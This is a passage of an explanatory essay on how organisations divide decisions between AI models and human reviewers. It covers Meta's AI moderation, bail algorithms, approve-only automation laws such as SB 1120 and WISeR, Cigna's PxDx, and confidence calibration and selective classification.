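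The experiment tests only part of the routing problem, because comments the rules did not cover got no action and no review, as is common on forums with volunteer moderators. The results show how good the model's removals were, but give little evidence about toxic comments that stayed up or how well people would have judged the rest.

### What organisations need to know about their reviewers

The main practical objection to routing by comparison is that it requires both human decisions and the right answers for every kind of case. An insurer that automates 94% of its claims has no recent human decisions on those claims, yet it would have to search them to find letters that its model misreads. It could send a random sample of the automated claims to handlers. In 200 claims with letters, it should expect the model to make about 16 mistakes and the handlers two, which is a clear difference.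 In 200 routine thefts, it should expect four mistakes from the model and eight from the handlers, but chance could easily hide or reverse that difference.

Supporters reply that the human decisions needn't cover the whole dataset. In their test with real people's answers, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 images. They trained a model on these to predict human mistakes and used its predictions for another 50,000 images. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on handling missing human decisions while controlling how much work each expert receives. However, an organisation can do only so much without cases that both sides have judged. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 result by Peng and colleagues that no method of combining two sets of calibrated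 predictions is guaranteed to beat both without data on how the two relate, except under restrictive conditions.

Reviewers also differ in accuracy. Suppose one handler errs on 10% of a certain kind of claim, another on 40%, and the model on 20%. The handlers' average is 25%, so a rule based on it would give these claims to the model, even though the first handler would make half as many errors. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) trains a model together with a rule that chooses among several experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) works on guarantees that earlier loss functions for this kind of training lacked. These methods need decisions from each expert, which an employer with high staff turnover may not have, and they may send the best reviewer more cases than one person can handle.

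A rule based on typical reviewers may be good enough. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, arguing that human decision-makers share some common tendencies. CoDoC provides some support for this. When its developers tested it on British mammogram readers whose decisions it hadn't trained on, it did better than every one of them at finding cancers, clearing healthy women or both.

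A harder problem is that routing changes which cases reviewers see. The British readers made their decisions during ordinary screening, in which nearly all the women were healthy. Under CoDoC they would see mostly mammograms with doubtful scores, and their accuracy on these might change. Amin and colleagues point out that learning to defer treats how the human decides as fixed. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* lists a 2026 paper by Montreuil and colleagues on deferral when conditions change over time. An organisation can measure its reviewers again after it introduces routing and adjust the rule. But each adjustment changes the mix of cases again, and the organisation will get new human decisions only on the cases it still sends to people, unless it keeps paying them to review some that the model would have settled.

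## The case for removing most human review

If a model judges nearly every kind of case better than reviewers do, routing each case to whichever is more accurate leaves people with almost nothing to decide, as CoDoC's tests on the two strongest tuberculosis systems suggested. Supporters of much wider automation think many organisations are now in this position. They argue that reviewers are inconsistent and often overrule correct machine decisions, and that language models can now apply a written policy directly, which only people could do before. They would keep people for the most serious appeals and send very few other cases to human review.

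### When people overrule a better model

Some of the most detailed evidence on people overruling algorithms comes from American bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points-based algorithm rated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest before the case ended, and it recommended release or detention. The judges were free to ignore it, and they detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

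A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct, even if she is bad at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, but the court assigned judges to similar defendants more or less at random. The researchers could therefore estimate how all defendants at a given level of risk would have behaved by looking at the judges who released nearly everyone at that level.

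Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have had less misconduct by choosing at random. The weaker judges were also inconsistent. They detained many more low-risk people after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by up to about 12 percentage points.

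These judges worked much as reviewers do, usually deciding from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The study also measured accuracy by later events, so its result doesn't depend on one person's opinion of another's decision. Those events included new arrests, however, which partly reflect where the police are looking.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to facts the algorithm didn't use, such as mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. An employer that wanted to keep its best reviewers and automate the others' work would first have to identify the best ones. With about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well any individual judge performed.

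Angelova and colleagues also describe earlier studies of overrides. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm's advice made worse hires overall. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, could not be justified by measurable differences between patients. However, Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. A high override rate therefore does not by itself show that people are making mistakes.

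Laboratory experiments show a similar result on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, a model alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the model was better alone, but the combination beat both by 0.46 where the person was better.

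In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the model 73%, and people who saw the model's predictions 69%. A company that compared the combined system only with unaided staff would see a gain of 14 points and might never notice that it could have gained 18 by using the model alone. In another experiment with the same design, which used bird photographs, the model scored 73%, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the model.

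Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) extended their work to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find papers and extract results from 420 of them, and made small checks themselves. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

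Most of these experiments didn't test routing, though. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing input from the model. Only three experiments gave people and models separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the margin of error was wide, from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. The experiments are a good reason not to let people overrule a better model on every case, but they give much less reason to stop sending people a few well-chosen cases.

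### Models that read the policy

Older moderation models learn from labelled examples, so if a platform changes its definition of hate speech, people have to label examples under the new rules before engineers can retrain the model. This can take months, and until then the platform depends on its reviewers to apply the change. A language model can receive the written policy together with the post, so the platform can change how it enforces a rule by editing that policy.

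In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) argues that this changes what platforms can reasonably automate. Dave Willner has worked in the field for nearly two decades and co-founded Zentropi, which sells such a system, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He says platforms built appeals and human review to catch the mistakes of models that only roughly matched their policies, and he calls that arrangement expensive, slow and increasingly unsustainable as AI-generated posts multiply.

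Zentropi's model, CoPE, is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card and answers in less than a fifth of a second. Willner reports that it matches GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at labelling content under whatever rules it receives. Users had been asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress or sexualise real people in photographs, and Willner made a filter for such requests in about an hour as a demonstration. The filter handled euphemisms, one-word commands and several languages. Willner tested it only on examples from X, and expects it to be somewhat less accurate on examples from elsewhere.

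He limits his claim to categories where people can reasonably agree on what a policy means, and he doesn't propose abolishing human review. He accepts that a machine may not be able to apply a standard such as "this feels creepy", and says that performance across languages is still difficult to test.

Supporters of wider automation can also argue that a model can probably apply a rule that is clear enough for reviewers to agree on. When a rule is less clear, the outcome of human review depends partly on which reviewer gets the post, so the platform might do better to have its experts clarify the rule once than to have thousands of reviewers interpret it separately. That works only if somebody can write the rule clearly enough, and Willner himself expects writing clear instructions to become the new bottleneck.

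### Meta's replacement of reviewers

Meta has acted on much of this argument. On 19 March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems for content enforcement wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models and that the companies that have supplied reviewers include Accenture. People would still make the most complex and serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

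In the early results Meta announced, one system found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which review teams had caught. Another caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also described an account takeover in which someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step might look harmless to a reviewer, but the system identified the combination as a threat. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

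On 25 June the Financial Times reported in *Meta looks to AI to review harmful content in cost-cutting drive* (2026) that Meta was speeding up its shift to AI moderation. Language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to heise's summary of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. These cases would otherwise have gone to people, so Meta is using language models to shrink the review queue as well as to settle the clear cases.

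Accounts of the report disagree about when the first half was replaced. The Decoder gives 2025, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* gives 2026. The later date fits Meta's statements better, because the company was still describing early tests in March 2026. The newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality. It said that in tests since March, language models had on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations.

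Suppose that human reviewers find 1,000 violations in a set of posts and wrongly remove 100 harmless ones. On one reading of Meta's figures, the models would find 1,100 violations and wrongly remove 87 harmless posts, which would be better on both counts and cheaper. But in its published statements, Meta doesn't explain whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals or also missed violations. It also doesn't give the number of posts tested, their subjects and languages, or whether the human reviewers were specialists or contractors working quickly. Without the original error rates, readers can't tell whether 13% fewer mistakes means a fall from 10% to 8.7% or, for example, from 1% to 0.87%. Meta requires each model to meet accuracy benchmarks before deployment, but doesn't give the figures in its description of the process.

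Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that Meta's plan could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the company to publish its test results, including results for different cultures and conflict zones.

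Some of Meta's employees describe the results very differently. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts a Guardian article of 25 November 2026 in which several employees said that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, others no longer existed, and users found it harder to get a mistake corrected. Employees had already complained to the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which the company denied.

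In its reply to the Guardian, Meta repeated the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal. Appeals are a weaker safeguard if too few people are left to handle the difficult ones. The employees gave no error rates, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. Still, both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's figures are averages. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 on posts in English and 200 on those in other languages. If the models make 570 mistakes in English and 300 in other languages, the total falls by 13% even though mistakes in other languages rise by half.

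### What counts as a mistake

To count mistakes, Meta needs a correct answer for each post. Meta says it compares the models' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If the 13% figure comes from such a comparison, the models agreed with Meta's experts more often than ordinary reviewers did. This agreement is useful to a company that wants its rules applied consistently, but it doesn't show that the decisions were correct.

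Suppose experts judge 100 posts and get five wrong because they don't recognise irony in a regional dialect. A model makes the same five errors and three others. A reviewer who speaks the dialect judges those five posts correctly but makes two errors on other posts. Measured against the experts' judgements, the model appears to have made three errors and the reviewer seven, when the model actually made eight and the reviewer two.

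This matters more if the model learned from the same kinds of decisions that the company later uses to test it. According to heise, Meta's training material included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. A model trained this way may copy the reviewers' shared errors, and a test based on similar judgements would count the copied errors as correct answers. If the experts' errors are unrelated to the model's, the test would instead understate the model's accuracy, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong whenever the experts made a mistake.

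The problem is smaller when someone can check the answer against facts, such as whether a login page belongs to the bank or whether an account under a celebrity's name is genuine. Meta's case is therefore easier to test on scams and impersonation than on satire or hate speech, but Meta still needs to count both the violations it misses and the legitimate content it removes. Its new system cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, but that figure doesn't show how many genuine accounts the system removed.

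For posts whose meaning is open to interpretation, Meta could ask several experts, including native speakers, to judge each one separately without knowing what the model or the reviewer had decided. It could also publish how often the experts disagreed. If they disagreed on 10% of posts, a difference of one percentage point between models and reviewers might depend on which experts Meta had asked.

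## The case for human review of every harmful decision

Even Meta, which is automating quickly, plans to have people handle its most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Supporters of human review for every harmful decision would make it a general rule to assign cases by what is at stake. Software could pay an insurance claim by itself, but it could never refuse one, even with 99% confidence. This arrangement, called approve-only automation here, removes the upper threshold, so every claim that the software would have refused goes to a person.

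The main reason for having a person review every harmful decision is that wrong approvals and wrong refusals hurt different people. An insurer that pays an invalid claim loses money, but it can spread that loss across all its customers. If the insurer refuses a valid claim, the customer bears the loss alone, possibly while ill, and has to appeal to get the mistake corrected. If only five in 100 wrongly refused customers appeal, 95 refusals stand even if every appeal succeeds.

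Even with calibrated scores, some of the claims that software refuses at 0.97 confidence are honest. They look just like the rest in the data, so a high score doesn't protect the customers who made them. Michigan's MiDAS system, which accused people of unemployment fraud without human review, is a well-known example of the harm that can result.

A reviewer can also find out things that the file lacks. According to a statement published by the California State Senate in support of a 2024 health insurance law, an algorithm lacks full information about a patient's medical history and needs. The bail study supports this only in part, because most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Approve-only automation limits the risk that a reviewer's mistake poses to the applicant, because at worst the reviewer confirms a refusal that the software would have issued anyway.

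The organisation pays for this protection. Suppose the insurer with fallible reviewers has 100 claims scored 0.60. If it refuses them all automatically, it turns away 40 honest customers. Reviewers would approve 38 of the honest claims but also 12 of the 60 fraudulent ones, and those fraudulent payments and the reviews would together cost $25,000. On cost alone, human review is worthwhile only if wrongly refusing an honest customer does at least $658 of harm, over three times the $200 in the original example. Some supporters would reject this calculation because they think an organisation owes people a hearing before it harms them, whatever the cost.

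### What the rules let software decide

Lawmakers and regulators have written versions of this view into rules for health insurance, personal data and online platforms.

| Rule | What software may close alone | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Approvals, on one reading, and refusals unrelated to medical necessity | Decide any refusal, delay or change of care based on medical necessity |
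| Medicare's WISeR trial | Approvals of requests made in advance | Review every refusal, and every claim that had no advance request |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with no legal or similarly significant effect, and others that a contract, a law or explicit consent allows | Step in if the affected person asks, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | First decisions to remove a post or leave it up | Supervise the decision on every complaint |

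Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent clinician may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. According to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), state law already provided for licensed clinicians to decide such requests, so the act mainly makes explicit that software can't replace them.

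The ban mentions only adverse outcomes, which suggests that software may approve a request by itself. But the act also reserves determinations of medical necessity for clinicians, and *AI in Medicine* (2024), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, describes the act as requiring an individualised determination for each member. A strict reader could apply these requirements to approvals too.

Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) is a trial in Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Since January 2026, providers in six states have had to request approval in advance for certain services, such as epidural steroid injections for pain, or have their claims reviewed before payment. Private companies assess the requests using AI. Under the rules in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), published by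 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, software alone may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The provider can resubmit a refused request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with a clinician.

Automatic approval applies only to advance requests. If a provider doesn't submit one, a clinician reviews the claim whatever the outcome, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The private plans that many Medicare patients choose already had a similar rule. A physician or other suitable professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025).

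WISeR's future is uncertain. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the trial was still running in November under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December.

The European rules are weaker in one respect, because they often bring in a person only after the software has decided. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A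 law that authorises such decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards.

Article 22 doesn't distinguish between approvals and refusals, so it can also cover a loan approval, though few people would contest one. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the article simply by having an employee pass on a decision that the score determined. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that the contract exception would apply even where a person could have made the decision.

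The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets software make the first decision about a post and requires human involvement only when someone complains. Under Article 20, a user can complain about a removal, a restriction or a closed account, and someone who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Paragraph 6 requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt.

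### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's position

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Software can flag and prioritise posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. EFF says users should be able to appeal against any wrongful removal and explain the context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. It also wants companies to disclose when they use automation and to audit it for bias, particularly in conflict zones and in languages with little training data.

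EFF's position allows a first decision to remove content without a person's approval if the automated process passes a confidence test, but it guarantees human judgement on appeal. The test draws on the Santa Clara Principles, standards that civil-society groups drew up for platforms, which allow automated removal when there is "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process.

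EFF distrusts that first decision, citing leaked Meta documents showing that algorithms meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. In its first post, EFF quotes a Human Rights Watch warning that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes such removals destroy. An appeal can't fully repair that loss, since the person who filmed the crime may be dead or in hiding, and investigators who never saw the video don't know to ask for it. EFF acknowledges that automation can spare moderators from watching horrific material for low pay.

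Reviewing every removal beforehand would be expensive but perhaps possible. TikTok removed about 98 million uploads in the EU without human review in the first half of 2026. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take roughly 900 full-time reviewers. Many of those uploads were probably spam, so a platform could start with the removals that matter most, such as those of news footage or long-standing accounts.

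### When the reviewer only signs

Requiring a person to make a decision may achieve little if that person spends no time on the decision. The best-known example is PxDx, a system used by the American insurer Cigna, which ProPublica described in March 2023 from internal company records. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the treatment. If so, the claim can be approved automatically; otherwise, the system sends it to a company doctor to sign the refusal.

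Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal refusals for one test it planned to add to the system.

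Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. But a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may still have to pay the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case but let others continue, including claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members of its health plans. The plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge found that leaving that decision to an algorithm, as the patients alleged, would conflict with that wording. The ruling didn't establish that Cigna had broken the law.

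Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argues that the problem goes well beyond one company. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on experiments and field studies, he concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by making flawed algorithms seem legitimate. An agency can answer concerns about a tool by pointing to the person who signs off on its decisions, and if something goes wrong, that person may take the blame instead of the officials who bought the tool.

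Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification before the agency went ahead. The argument that stakes should determine who decides could still hold, but its supporters need evidence that reviewers catch wrong refusals. An insurer could collect some by mixing claims it knows to be valid into a batch of proposed refusals and counting how many the reviewers approve.

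WISeR shows why such evidence is needed. The clinicians who review refusals work for, or on behalf of, companies that Medicare pays for refusals. CMS has tried to limit the incentive to refuse. A company earns nothing for a refusal overturned on appeal, is paid only once per patient for each service however often it refuses, and loses money if its decisions are inaccurate or late. But EFF, which obtained records through a lawsuit, found that low scores for quality cut payments by only 5% to 10%. Two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

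Those numbers don't show how many refusals were wrong, since CMS chose services it considered prone to waste. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study in which use fell by 15% for epidural injections and 19.5% for the other services in the first six months, relative to earlier levels. One of the study's researchers said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to the AI.

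Delay can also harm patients whose care is never denied. In February 2026 CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three days. Hanson also describes a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. SB 1120 bars software from delaying care on medical grounds, but a shortage of reviewers can also delay care.

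### Wrong approvals

Approve-only automation also makes mistaken approvals harder to find than mistaken refusals. Reviewers see proposed refusals and can correct the bad ones, but nobody checks the approvals, and customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't entitled to.

Suppose fraudsters change their methods, and the model at the insurer with 100,000 claims a month now catches 70% of frauds instead of 90%. Reviewers would see 700 frauds a month instead of 900 and might conclude that fraud was falling, even though the number paid without review had tripled from 100 to 300. A company may also be tempted to approve more doubtful claims, because under the rule it must pay a reviewer for each refusal but not for each approval.

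For an insurer, the damage from a wrong approval is mostly financial, but in other settings an approval can also hurt people. Leaving up a threat or a scam on a platform benefits the person who posted it but exposes other users to harm. In medicine, an unnecessary procedure puts the patient at risk. CMS cites a 2019 estimate that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients. If the stakes determine who handles a case, some approvals also need human review, and someone has to choose which ones.

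### Where the four views disagree on the facts

Sending only the uncertain cases to people makes sense if most of the model's mistakes have low confidence scores. Thresholds and comparisons between models and reviewers are useful only while they stay accurate as cases change and people adapt to the system. Wide automation and approve-only automation both depend on how many serious errors are in the cases nobody checks. Sending each case to the model or the reviewer, whichever judges it better, requires reviewers to stay accurate when they see mostly difficult or suspicious cases. Human review of every harmful decision protects people only if reviewers have enough time to examine each case. Supporters of all four views also need to know whether showing reviewers the model's score helps them find its mistakes or makes them more likely to agree with it.

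## Whether confidence scores identify the machine's mistakes

Sending low-confidence cases to human reviewers catches a mistake only if the mistake has a low score. Calibration doesn't ensure this, because a model that gives every case the same score is perfectly calibrated if that score equals its accuracy. Routing also depends on ranking, which is good when wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. A model can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, if it gives all its right answers a score of 60% and all its wrong ones 55%, the scores are poor estimates of the chance that an answer is right, but a threshold of 58% would send all the mistakes to reviewers and none of the right answers.

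### Measuring calibration and ranking

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts cases into bands by score and finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

ECE = sum over all bands of (share of cases in the band) × |share right − average score|

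Suppose a model is about 95% confident on 600 claims and gets 93% of them right, and is about 70% confident on another 400 and gets 60% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.052. If the insurer automates only the 600, the relevant figure is the 0.02 gap between confidence and accuracy on those claims.

Two models with the same average error can differ greatly in their error at the highest confidence level. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an average error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

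The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) used both measures in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* to compare ways of scoring answers from one small language model. The model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about a passage of text, and got 81% right. The last column gives the share of answers that an organisation could automate if the automated answers had to be 95% accurate.

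| Source of the score | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on graded answers | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Laya, a separate decision model | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Second request, asking the model to grade its answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |

The three best-calibrated scores allowed almost no cases to be automated. The confidence that the model stated with its answer had a low expected calibration error (ECE) because most of its values were close to the model's overall accuracy, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The trained classifier, which reads the language model's internal state, gave scores that were too low on average but was the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

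Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, cut the trained classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.22 to 0.006. The scaling leaves the cases in the same order, so it can't repair poor ranking.

Alves and Vermeersch work for the company Egen AI and tested only one model, far smaller than the leading ones. However, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports a similar split for Laya. In one test, Laya's confidence scores were good as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). But they ranked decisions poorly, and few decisions had high enough confidence to automate. Another model, Jev, produced confidence scores that were useful for choosing what to review.

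### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among automated cases (the risk) against the share of cases automated (the coverage). To draw it, an analyst ranks past cases from highest to lowest confidence and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. At full coverage, where software decides every case, the curve reaches the model's overall error rate. It climbs to that rate from near zero if the score is useful, but is flat if the score is useless, because high-confidence cases are then wrong as often as the others.

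An insurer that tolerates a 1% error rate looks for the highest coverage at which the curve is at or below 1%. Since the choice depends on one part of the curve, a summary of the whole curve can mislead. Two other scores that Alves and Vermeersch tested both had an AUROC of 0.80, but at 95% accuracy one allowed 23% of the answers to be automated and the other 9%.

### A guarantee for the error rate

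A curve drawn from past cases partly reflects chance in which cases were sampled. If an insurer picks the threshold that gave 1% errors in its sample, the error rate on new claims may well be higher. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that accounts for this. The user sets a maximum error rate and δ, a small probability of exceeding it, and supplies cases with known answers that the model didn't train on.

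For a given threshold, the procedure counts the cases at or above it (n) and the errors among them (k). It then finds b, the error rate at which a sample of n cases would contain k or fewer errors with a probability of only δ:

sum from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. With 300 cases, no errors and a δ of 5%, b is about 1%. With 1,000 cases and five errors, the observed error rate is 0.5%, but b is slightly above 1%.

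If b is below the user's maximum, the procedure tries a lower threshold to automate more cases, and otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range of thresholds left to search. Testing several thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the procedure divides δ by the number of steps, which is 13 for 5,000 cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested confidence-based selection on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that got about 6.5% of them wrong. They first set a 1% limit on the error rate among the photographs the network accepted, allowing at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. The network accepted 79% of a fresh set of photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it accepted 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

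The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores. If the scores rank cases poorly, the procedure automates few of them. The guarantee does assume that the known answers are correct and that the sample and the future cases are independent draws from the same population. An insurer breaks the second assumption if its sample contains only claims that handlers reviewed, or if fraud has changed since it collected the sample. The limit applies to the automated cases as a whole, so it can hold while the software treats some customers much worse than others.

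### Errors hidden by an average

Suppose software settles 10,000 claims with 99% accuracy, making 100 mistakes. Customers writing in a second language submit 500 of these claims, and the software is right on only 90% of them, making 50 mistakes. Their claims are 5% of the total but account for half the errors. The insurer could correctly report an overall error rate of 1%, even though the rate for these customers is 19 times the rate for the others.

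Raising the threshold can widen such gaps. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts in which misleading clues were common. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models declined more cases, but the groups for which the clues were wrong gained less accuracy or lost some. When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another went from answering every case to answering half, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% for the worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. When models identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the threshold rose. On the other three collections, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

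The X-ray task, detecting fluid around the lungs, shows how this can happen. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It will then be confident and wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been treated yet.

Jones and colleagues explain the threshold's effect by placing each case on a line, at its confidence score if the answer is right and at minus that score if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the cases in a wider strip around zero. For most groups, the remaining cases are mainly correct answers, on the right of the line, but a group with many confident mistakes has a large share on the left. Jones and colleagues prove that if a group's cases form a symmetrical distribution of a common kind, raising the threshold increases accuracy when the group's initial accuracy is 50% or more and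 reduces it when initial accuracy is lower.

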